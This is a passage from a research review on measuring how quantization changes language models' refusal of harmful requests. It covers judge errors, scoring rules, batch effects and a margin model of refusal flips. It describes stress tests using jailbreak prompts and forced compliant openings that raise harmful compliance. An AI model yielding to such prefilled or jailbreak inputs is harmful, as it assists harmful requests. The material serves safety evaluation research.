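The way researchers score replies can produce part of the score difference that an audit attributes to quantization. To estimate how large that part is, Abbas and colleagues ran eight instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on identical items at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4. They first evaluated the models with methods common in this research, then varied one method at a time while keeping the models and items fixed.

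### How a judge's errors enter the result

A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is $\pi$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

The first part counts the refusals that the judge catches, and the second counts other replies that it mistakes for refusals. Let $\Delta$ stand for a value in the quantized copy minus the same value at full precision, and let the subscripts $q$ and $f$ mark the two versions. The measured change is then

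$$\Delta m = \Delta\pi\,(s_f + c_f - 1) + \pi_q\,\Delta s - (1 - \pi_q)\,\Delta c$$

The first term is the true change multiplied by a factor that is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so it can shrink an effect but can't reverse it unless the judge does worse than chance. The second term is the change in sensitivity, weighted by how common refusals are. It matters if, for example, the quantized model words its refusals in ways that a keyword rule misses. The third term is the change in specificity. If the quantized model opens more of its harmful answers with an apology, the judge may count more of them as refusals, which would hide a real drop in refusals.

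The made-up cases below all use a judge with a specificity of 90%. Each arrow runs from full precision to 4 bits.

| Case | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 70% → 60% | 80% → 80% | 59% → 52% |
| Effect created | 70% → 70% | 80% → 70% | 59% → 52% |
| Effect reversed | 70% → 74% | 80% → 70% | 59% → 54.4% |

When the judge's error rates are constant, the factor is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, so a real drop of 10 points appears as 7. The same measured rates appear when the model refuses as often as before but the judge misses more of its refusals. In the last case, refusals rise by 4 points and the measured rate falls by 4.6. Checking the judge only at full precision can't distinguish these cases. Dividing the measured drop of 7 points by 0.7 recovers the true drop of 10 when the judge's error rates are constant, but when the refusal rate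 hasn't changed, it inflates a spurious drop of 7 to 10.

Scoring refusals by keyword can make refusal appear to fall when it has not. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed the key-value cache of Qwen2.5-3B by eviction, which deletes stored results instead of rounding them. They put about 2,000 tokens of filler before each of 200 harmful requests and kept 30% of the cache. Refusal fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by a keyword rule, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier. A human annotator labelled the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were refusals without the usual phrases. The gap disappeared when Chen and colleagues removed the filler or used an eviction method that selects tokens by attention.

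The judge can also change between sets of labels. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that one judge measured a change in biased endorsements of −7.0 points for a 4-bit build, instead of −0.4. The judge had labelled the full-precision answers before a change to its client software and the 4-bit answers after it. A second judge's labels showed no change. Banterhearts's use of two different judges for the Llama models carries a similar risk.

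A good classifier can avoid most of this error. In their study of cache quantization, Xu and colleagues checked WildGuard, a classifier for refusals and harmful replies, against blind human labels of replies from four models. WildGuard agreed with the human labels 94.0% of the time, and using the human labels instead changed the flip rates by at most 2 points.

### Refusal detectors compared with human labels

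In their first evaluation, Abbas and colleagues used a keyword detector that searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases such as "I cannot". Two annotators then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests. The detector had found only 33% of the AdvBench refusals. This overstates its usual failure rate, because the sample deliberately included 20 replies that showed two known faults in the detector. Its phrase list did not match the curly apostrophes that one model family used, and it missed some refusals that began only after a long preamble. Outside those 20 replies, the detector found 60%. A corrected version, which handles both kinds of apostrophe and searches the whole reply, found 80% of the refusals in the sample, and 80% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

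With the corrected detector, the average refusal rate across the eight models fell 4.7 points, from 58.0% at full precision to 53.3% at 4 bits. Refusal fell significantly in four models. The other four changed by no more than 1.2 points, but at full precision each had refused either more than 90% or less than 2% of the requests, which left some of them little room to change.

To estimate the true change, Abbas and colleagues sorted all the AdvBench replies into four cells, according to whether the detector found a refusal and whether a small classifier, Llama Guard 3, found harm. The human labels gave the share of real refusals and of harmful compliance within each cell. Multiplying those shares by the size of each cell at each precision gave the estimated rates:

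| Measure | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected detector | 58.0% | 59.4% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 60.9% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, human-calibrated | 63.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, human-calibrated | 28.0% | 27.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

By this estimate, about 2.6 of the 4.7 points became harmful compliance and 1.0 became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. Abbas and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.1 to detector error. Non-refusal is therefore a poor measure of harm, even when the detector works reasonably well. When WildGuard was used instead of Llama Guard to define the cells, refusal fell by 3.9 points and harmful compliance rose by 3.0.

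The estimate assumes that the human-labelled replies represent their cells, and that within a cell the shares of refusals and harmful replies are the same at every precision. Abbas and colleagues used a tipping-point analysis to find how wrong the second assumption must be to overturn the results. The estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear if quantization to 4 bits lowered the share of harmful replies by 2.6 points within every cell, and would double if quantization raised that share by the same amount. The estimated drop in refusal would persist with an error of up to 3.6 points. The 51 labelled replies from these two precisions are far too few to test the assumption, because the difference in harmful compliance between them is +4.9 points with a 95% interval from −23.1 to +31.0.

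The assumption also tends to make the calibrated change smaller than the measured one. In the made-up case with constant error, the share of real refusals falls from 95% to 92% among flagged replies and from 34% to 25% among unflagged ones, only because refusals have become rarer. Pooling these shares over both precisions would give an estimated drop of 4.5 points, when the judge measured 7 and the true drop was 10. Sorting the replies with two instruments should reduce this bias but may not remove it. The true drop in refusal could therefore exceed 3.6 points, and some or all of the 1.1 points of "detector error" could come from the calibration method. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because WildGuard and the corrected detector give the same direction in each of the eight models.

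Constant error may also explain a gap between the judge's labels and human labels in Kaya's study. The judge labeled 21.1% of one model's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% for human labelers. The shift under 4-bit quantization was also smaller in the judge's labels than in the human labels.

### Multiple-choice scoring

Tests such as TruthfulQA and HaluEval need no refusal detector, but researchers still have to choose how to extract an answer. In cloze scoring, the software appends each option to the question separately, without listing the others, and picks the one the model scores highest. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the software picks the most probable letter.

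Cloze scoring also needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths. Suppose one option has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1 each, and another has six tokens at −0.5 each. Summing the log-probabilities favors the short option (−2 against −3), while averaging them per token favors the long one (−0.5 against −1). Neither rule is wrong, but rounding the weights can change the two scores differently.

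Abbas and colleagues found that the choice of rule could decide whether quantization appeared to help or harm. For SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions, going from full precision to 4 bits changed accuracy as follows:

| Scoring rule | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, mean per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, sum | +0.8 |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

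All except the +0.8 are statistically significant. Depending on which single rule they used, a researcher could report that 4-bit quantization makes this model better, worse or no different at rejecting made-up answers.

Some of the lettered results reflect a preference for a position rather than knowledge. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the options reversed, so it chose the first option almost every time. Its cloze score was 47.6%, close to chance. Across the four test sets combined, 4-bit quantization significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11.0 points. When the correct answer is always first, a change in this preference can be mistaken for a gain or loss of knowledge.

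TruthfulQA's single-answer version also lists the correct option first. On this version, none of the 48 cloze comparisons between a quantized model and its original showed a significant change, but 10 of the 32 lettered comparisons did. Those ten changes largely match the shifts in position preference, so they are weak evidence that quantization changed how truthfully the models answered.

Cloze and lettered scoring still disagree about the effects of quantization after averaging over option orders. Across 64 measured effects, excluding those on TruthfulQA, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.10. By comparing random halves of each test set, Abbas and colleagues estimated that noise would limit the correlation to about 0.77 even if both methods measured the same change. When they rotated the options through every position and averaged the results, the correlation was still only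 0.13. They recommend cloze scoring for small models, with results under several length rules shown side by side. Of the ten changes that were significant under the mean rule, only one, on the school science questions in ARC-Easy, stayed significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules. None of the six 4-bit effects on HaluEval did.

### Why LLM.int8() answers depend on the batch

Software usually runs several prompts through a model together as a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the result. According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software blogger Willison, varying batch sizes are the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. This effect can occur without quantization.

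In tests by Abbas and colleagues, rearranging batches of HaluEval questions changed at most 0.6% of a model's answers at 16 bits, but 0.8% to 6.4% with LLM.int8(). Running the same arrangement twice gave the same answers, so randomness in the software did not cause the changes. Across the six models tested, the number of answers changed by rearranging the 8-bit batches was 57% to 119% of the number changed by going from 16 to 8 bits. Padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers, even when each prompt ran by itself.

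One possible cause is that LLM.int8() rounds activations to integers. If an activation divided by its scale is 41.4999 in one batch and 41.5001 in another, it rounds to 41 in the first and 42 in the second. Rounding turns a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1, which later layers can amplify. Each row of activations has its own scale, so one prompt's activations do not directly affect the scale used for another's.

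As Dettmers and colleagues describe it, LLM.int8() handles outliers by keeping a whole dimension in 16 bits if at least one value in it exceeds a threshold. One prompt with an extreme value can therefore change the precision used on that dimension for every prompt in the batch.

Abbas and colleagues changed the threshold to test whether batch dependence comes from the outlier treatment or from rounding the activations. When they switched off the outlier treatment, so that the software rounded every row separately, the dependence remained in five of six models. This setting damaged the sixth, SmolLM2-1.7B, too badly for the test to be informative. When they kept the activations in 16 bits, the dependence fell to the level of the original models. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause it, although the outlier treatment may add to it in normal use. With NF4, which rounds only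 the weights, rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of answers.

Refusals show the same instability. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the 520 AdvBench requests in two different orders, which changed the composition of the batches. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical and one refusal label changed. At 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. Still, going from 16 to 8 bits raised the refusal rate by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other. Batch composition thus strongly affects which prompts change label under quantization but has little effect on the overall refusal rate.

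### Which published findings these problems could explain

Small changes in refusal are the most vulnerable to measurement error. If the true refusal rate is about 60%, an 8-point fall in the judge's sensitivity would be enough to produce the 4.7-point drop that the corrected detector recorded. Errors of similar size could hide or create the changes of a few points that audits report for many 4-bit builds, including Kadadekar's Q4_K_M builds. These results limit how large the true change can be, but they can't show that refusal stayed the same.

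Larger losses are also doubtful if only a keyword rule detects them. When Chen and colleagues applied cache eviction to a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, keyword refusal fell by 57 points while their classifier's score stayed at 100%. Nobody checked those replies by hand, but the case shows that a large drop in keyword refusal does not prove that refusal really fell. Kadadekar's keyword rule and judge differed by 65 points on the refusal rate of Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build. Given that gap, a modest change in wording could account for much of the 11 to 16 points that Mistral's other builds lost under the keyword rule.

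Al Hakim and colleagues found that their GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower than the original model on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, although its replies to harmful English requests hardly changed. A new preference for one letter or position could explain this difference, and rotating the answer options would test that. The results from Abbas and colleagues make this explanation possible but don't show that it is correct, because they tested neither GPTQ nor any model of that size. Abbas and colleagues also traced the two largest increases in ECE to changes in how often the models answered "yes".

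The batch effect mainly affects studies that count flips under LLM.int8(). It has less influence on the rates that audits report at 8 bits, and it can't explain losses in formats that keep activations at 16 bits, such as the AWQ and GPTQ builds in these audits.

Some AWQ and GPTQ losses are too large for judge error to be a plausible explanation. The same judge labelled both Phi-2 builds, and its labels put the refusal rate at 70.0% before GPTQ and 41.9% after. If the true rate had stayed at 70%, the judge's sensitivity would have had to fall by about 40 points. For the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same calculation gives about 32 points. Kadadekar's second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies it relabelled, which makes a drop of that size in one judge's sensitivity unlikely. Human labels for these builds would rule out an error that both judges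 share, but the comparisons would still be uncertain because Banterhearts ran the quantized builds and their baselines in different programs.

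## Whether quantization acts as random noise on refusal

The audits do not explain why quantization sometimes changes refusal. Rounding errors might act like random noise, in which case only their size would matter. Their particular pattern could also matter, so that one 4-bit build of a model refuses more often than the original and another refuses less often. An evaluation of one build would then be a poor guide to the other.

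### The margin model

Suppose a model has to choose between refusing and complying. Its margin, $m$, is the log-probability by which the option it prefers leads the other. Quantization alters both scores, so the margin becomes $m + \varepsilon$. The simplest theory treats the error $\varepsilon$ as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, unrelated to the margin. The decision flips when the error points against the margin and exceeds it, which happens with probability

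$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The decision flips half the time at an exact tie, 16% of the time at a margin of $s$, and about 2% of the time at a margin of $2s$.

Suppose quantization adds noise with standard deviation $s = 0.5$ to the margins of 1,000 harmful prompts. On 860 of them the margin is 3 or more, so practically none flip. On the other 140 the margin is only 0.25, and the model refuses 100 of these and complies with 40. Each of the 140 has a 31% chance of flipping, given by $\Phi(-0.5)$, so about 31 refusals turn into compliance and about 12 compliant replies turn into refusals. Churn is 4.3%, and the compliance rate rises by 1.9 percentage points.

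The noise in this example is unbiased. The refusal rate falls because more refusals than compliant replies were close to the boundary. With 70 prompts on each side, churn would still be 4.3 points, but the net shift would be zero. Unbiased noise can therefore lower the refusal rate, so a fall in that rate does not prove that quantization pushes a model towards compliance.

If the theory is correct, flips should cluster at small margins, and near ties should flip about half the time. Reversing the sign of every error should also not change the expected net shift, because a normal distribution around zero is symmetric. In the example, the refusal rate should fall by about 1.9 points either way.

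### Refusal in the first few tokens

Refusal may be unusually sensitive to noise because it depends so heavily on the start of the reply. A reply usually refuses if it opens with "I can't" and helps if it opens with "Sure", so changing a single token near the start can determine whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues showed in 2025 that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, likewise place the activations that mediate refusal in the earliest part of the reply.

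Kaya's data show how much refusal depends on the way a reply begins. Kaya supplied three full-precision models with the first tokens of a compliant reply, and the table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered, as counted by the judge.

| Model | No tokens supplied | 2 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% |
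| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Two tokens are enough to bring Llama-3.2-3B from 6.4% to 29.0%, and six more add almost nothing.

A model can decide early in its response whether to refuse and still strongly favor one option. Noise would not change a strongly favored refusal, but jailbreaks and forced openings plausibly bring the probabilities of refusing and complying closer together, so that noise could change the outcome.

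Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) measured refusal margins at the first token of the reply, comparing random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding error. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model, as the theory predicts. But the noise model predicted fewer flips than occurred. So even for refusal, margins identify the prompts at risk better than they predict how many will flip.

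The effects of very coarse quantization are even harder to explain as random noise. Xu and colleagues, who studied quantization of the key-value cache, attribute sudden collapses in refusal to narrow refusal margins. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one. If many refusals have similar margins, a modest increase in noise can put them all at risk together. Zero-mean noise can flip a choice between two options at most half the time, but a refusal competes with many possible openings, so strong enough noise could still cause a 91.8% loss. General damage to the model could also explain such losses. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe XSTest prompts it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of the safe ones, up from 2.0%. That looks more like a model losing the ability to tell requests apart than a push toward either compliance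 or refusal.

### Flips on other kinds of decision

Most tests of the margin model use exam questions, preferences between two texts or the next token of ordinary prose. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven question sets. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That percentage excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the number of changed answers by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

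Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out, even though there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer has to land on the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the top two options, because answers with smaller margins change more easily. On MMLU, the average margin for Llama-2-70B Chat was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and a 4-bit build changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The cancellation therefore depends on how exam answers happen to be distributed, and refusals and compliance may not balance in the same way.

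Dutta and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens before and after quantization. The quantized values looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so symmetric noise of any size leaves it unchanged. This helps explain why perplexity fails to reflect many of the changes quantization causes. They call added noise a good analogy for compression but leave open whether it is an accurate description.

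The most detailed test of the formula is on reward models, which score replies so that developers can use the scores to train models or select replies. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight of them to 4 bits with up to four methods. The margin here is the difference between two replies' scores, and the researchers calculated $s$ from how much those differences changed, without fitting it to the flips. In one 1-billion-parameter model, NF4 reversed 119 of 2,985 preferences. Of these, 60 changed from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

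Across the 30 combinations of model and method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins smaller than $2s$. The theory also explains why small models are more fragile. Under NF4, 24.9% of the comparisons made by a 0.6-billion-parameter model had margins this small, compared with 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

The formula was less accurate at predicting the number of flips. It overestimated the number in all 30 cases, typically by 20 to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues have no explanation for this. Counting flips on a few hundred examples gave a better estimate of churn on similar data, with an average error of 0.99 points compared with 2.35 for the formula. The normal distribution also didn't improve the ranking of which comparisons would flip, because any rule that uses only the margin ranks them in the same order.

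With ordinary language models as judges, the formula could fail in the other direction, predicting too few flips. Shewale and colleagues asked three chat models which of two replies was better and calculated the margin from the scores of the answers "A" and "B". For a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of the flipped verdicts had margins of three to five times $s$, where normally distributed noise should flip almost none. This failure matters for refusal because a chat model deciding whether to help is more like these judges than like a network trained to output one score.

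There is good evidence that the errors favor neither direction on average. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports results for two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. On school mathematics problems, quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits flipped 47% of near ties in one model and 51% in the other. A normal curve fitted to the data matched the observed flip rates to within 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average.

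Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, reached a similar result on a much larger scale, with 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio gave each copy the same text as its original and compared their preferred next tokens. When the errors are small, the flip rate is roughly

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$$

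where $\rho(0)$ is the density of decisions right at a tie and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ is the average size of the change in margin. The half is there because only a change towards the boundary can flip a decision. If 10% of margins lay evenly between 0 and 1, and quantization moved margins by 0.2 on average, about 1% of decisions would flip. In the data, 50.4% of changes to fragile decisions reduced the margin (the median over 372 copies). Quantization and pruning also moved margins much as random noise in the weights did.

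Felicio's average covers all kinds of next-token choices in mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia text. Errors that balance out across these could still consistently favor either refusal or compliance on the narrow class of prompts where the model is choosing between them. Felicio makes a related distinction between how many decisions change and how serious those changes are.

Other researchers have questioned whether the mean error is zero. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization shrinks margins, so that a margin $m$ becomes $cm + b$, with $c$ usually below 1. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that the fitted shrinkage predicts the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone doesn't cause flips, since a smaller positive margin is still positive, but it lets the same noise cause more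 of them. In the worked example, $c = 0.8$ would reduce the thin margins from 0.25 to 0.2, raise churn from 4.3 to 4.8 points and barely change the net shift.

Khan and Tiwari (2026) later retested this in *Sirius-Tiamat* and found hardly any shrinkage. They rounded the weights of a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options, and the fitted $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 from 8 bits down to 3. Instead, the margins at each bit width dropped by a roughly constant amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, while the noise around that drop grew from 0.14 to 2.47. The model is small and of an unusual kind, so this doesn't refute Wu and colleagues on language models. Shewale and colleagues did see margins shrink under one of their methods, but adding shrinkage and an offset to the formula improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 cases.

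Under either account, the drop that Khan and Tiwari measured weakens whichever option the model preferred, whether refusal or compliance. If borderline prompts were evenly split between the two, quantization could change the refusal rate only by favouring one of them, and neither account includes such an effect.

Across the tests, flips were more common where the model was uncertain or its margins were small. In tests of social bias, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that up to 21% of responses flipped with no change in the overall score, and that responses given with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times more likely to flip. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) also traces errors by quantized agents to small margins. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on familiar tasks, where 4% of margins were below 1, and 21.4% on unfamiliar tasks, where 59% of margins were below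 1. If refusal works the same way, a safety test made up of easy requests will underestimate how often decisions flip on harder prompts.

Some decisions would flip without any quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two decision models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,400 classification and reasoning questions. Restarting the server, changing the inference software or changing the batch size altered between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. Going from 16 bits to Q8_0 within one program altered 0.88% and 1.04%, close to the top of that range. The 4-bit builds altered 3.5% to 5.8%, more than any of the other changes. A few flips at 8 bits therefore can't safely be attributed to quantization, but most flips at 4 bits can.

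### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya applied these ideas to refusal with two kinds of test. The forced-start test is the eight-token test above, run on 562 harmful requests. The openings were written by a copy of the same model that had been edited to no longer refuse. In the free-start test, the model received 400 unmodified jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote its own opening. Both tests used the same three models, and the main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest with groups of 64. Kaya recorded the main tests in a private repository, not a public registry, before collecting the data for them.

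The 8-bit builds served as a baseline for meaningless label changes. Running the same full-precision weights twice gave identical text every time. The 8-bit builds reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the original replies word for word, and they changed up to a tenth of the labels without significantly changing the rate. At 4 bits, the share of labels that changed roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% in the forced start. Kaya therefore disregards individual label changes and looks at net shifts.

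The table gives those shifts in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more compliance.

| Model | Forced start, 8 bits | Forced start, 4 bits (judge) | Forced start, 4 bits (human labels) | Free start, 4 bits (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

Only two of the shifts under 4-bit quantization are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B more often continued a harmful reply that someone had started for it, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks less often.

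The judge and the human labels both show Qwen2.5-3B shifting towards harm, but they differ threefold on the size of the shift. Kaya, the only annotator, labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had rated one reply harmful and the other not. By Kaya's labels, only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful in 34 pairs, and only the original's in 9. This is strong evidence of a shift towards harm, but the net difference of 25 pairs is only 4.4 points across all 562 prompts.

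The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same label. The judge called neither reply harmful on 393 prompts, and Kaya labelled 25 of those, so each represents about 16 prompts and counts for 2.8 points. About five such pairs could account for nearly all of the 15 points. The interval around +19.4 is therefore wide, from +6.0 to +33.4. The judge did undercount harm, mainly in replies that started to comply and then hit the 128-token limit, so the true shift may well exceed 6.2 points. But +19.4 is too uncertain to quote as the size of the effect.

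The result for Llama-3.2-3B rests on more data. The model's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 prompts changing from compliance to refusal and 13 the other way. The 8-bit build's compliance fell by 1.3 points, which is not significant. The 10.2-point drop was similar with a higher limit on reply length, but shrank to 5.0 points on a different set of harmful requests. It mostly disappeared when Kaya forced the replies to open with "Sure, here is". The effect seems to depend on the model generating its own opening, as one would expect if the opening words determine whether it refuses.

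The 4-bit Llama was not clearly safer, because it also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% before quantization. It refused XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts about as often as before, so it had apparently become more likely to refuse the jailbreak style and no better at recognising harm. The WildJailbreak comparison was exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the drop in compliance. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction, refusing 8.6 points fewer of the same harmless requests.

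General loss of ability does not explain the pattern. Kaya measured this loss as the drop in the log-probability that each build gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models but had the larger of the two significant shifts by the judge's count. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more than any other format, but its forced-start shift was only −0.7 points.

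### Same-sized errors in other patterns

The margin model could still account for both shifts. If four times as many compliant replies as refusals had thin margins in Llama's free start, unbiased noise would produce a split much like 54 to 13. Any noise of that size would do the same, so Kaya tested the idea by building models with other errors in place of the rounding error.

Each control adds an error of the right size to every row of weights. The earlier example of rounding four weights to 4 bits shows how this works.

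| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Real rounding error | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Mirrored | 0.14 | −0.32 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian (one example) | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.726 |
| Half-size | 0.11 | −0.305 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Doubled | 0.08 | −0.29 | −0.04 | 0.70 |

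The mirrored version reverses every error. Shuffling keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights in the same group, and the Gaussian version replaces them with random noise of the same overall size. The last two rows scale the real error pattern. All of these models store their weights in 16 bits, so the only trace of quantization is the error pattern that some of them keep. As a check, Kaya added the unaltered rounding error to the 16-bit weights, which reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points).

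Kaya ran the controls only in the two settings that had shown a shift. The results, again in points of compliance, were:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
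| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Under the decision rule, Kaya would attribute a shift to the model's own tendency to move in that direction if the six random builds, on average, clearly moved the same way as the real one and the mirrored error did not reverse the shift. The shift would count as specific to the rounding error if either the mirrored build clearly moved the opposite way, or the random builds' average shift was close to zero and the real build's shift clearly differed from it.

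Both shifts met the last condition. The random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. The real builds differed from those averages by +5.8 and −9.1 points, respectively. Both mirrored builds moved in the opposite direction from the real ones. Neither mirrored shift was significant on its own, but each mirrored build differed clearly from its real counterpart.

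Compliance changed almost in proportion to the size of the error. Kaya fitted a line through the builds with mirrored, half-size, real and doubled error, and found a slope of +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. The half-size Llama build is the most worrying because a check based on perplexity would probably miss the change in its behavior. Its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points, although its predictions on harmless text were almost the same as the original's, with a loss of 0.005 in log-probability per token.

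### Noise with a shared push

Unbiased noise can produce a shift that grows with the error. In the worked example, halving $s$ would cut the net shift from 1.9 points to about 1.0. The mirrored builds are harder to reconcile with unbiased noise, because symmetric noise should move the rate in the same direction regardless of the errors' sign. Kaya's results contradict the margin model's assumption that the errors average zero over the prompts in question, but the rest of the model can be kept.

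The random-noise account can be repaired by adding a shift, $b$, that is the same for every prompt. In the worked example, suppose the rounding error moves every margin by 0.25 towards compliance and the noise stays the same. The 100 thin refusals now have margins of zero, and 50 of them flip. The 40 thin compliant replies now have margins of 0.5, and about 6 flip. The net change is 4.4 points towards compliance. Mirroring the rounding error reverses $b$, so about 16 refusals and 20 compliant replies flip, a net change of 0.4 points towards refusal. In Kaya's data, the mirrored build also moves in the opposite direction and by less.

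On this view, half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts estimates the part that depends on the sign of the error, which is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum estimates the part that doesn't depend on the sign, which is the only part symmetric noise could produce. It is +1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama, so thin margins on one side of the boundary might explain up to about a third of Llama's shift.

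A model probably uses much the same weights to refuse different requests, so a fixed quantization error in those weights could plausibly shift many refusal margins in the same direction, even if the error averaged out over the varied text that Felicio tested. Shewale and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in the reward-model study, when they gave quantized language-model judges wrong but persuasive solutions to mathematics problems. With the same quantization method, Qwen2.5-7B became easier to fool, while Mistral-7B became harder to fool.

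Random noise can also shift refusal in one direction, because a Gaussian error, like a rounding error, is fixed once drawn. These results therefore don't show that rounding has a special effect on refusal. Refusal moved by +6.5 points in one of Llama's Gaussian builds and by −7.3 and −6.0 in two of the shuffled ones, and all three intervals exclude zero. The six random builds have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, whereas the choice of prompts alone would produce only about 2. The real build lies 1.8 standard deviations from the random average, which is not extraordinary. For Qwen2.5-3B the figure is 2.8.

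Kaya's intervals for the difference between real and random builds account for uncertainty about prompts but not about which random errors were drawn, and six draws are too few to show reliably how often chance alone would produce a shift of 10 points. If Kaya had mirrored and scaled the Gaussian build that moved by +6.5, it might have behaved just as the rounding error did. Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", but the term is therefore best taken to mean specific to the error in the real build.

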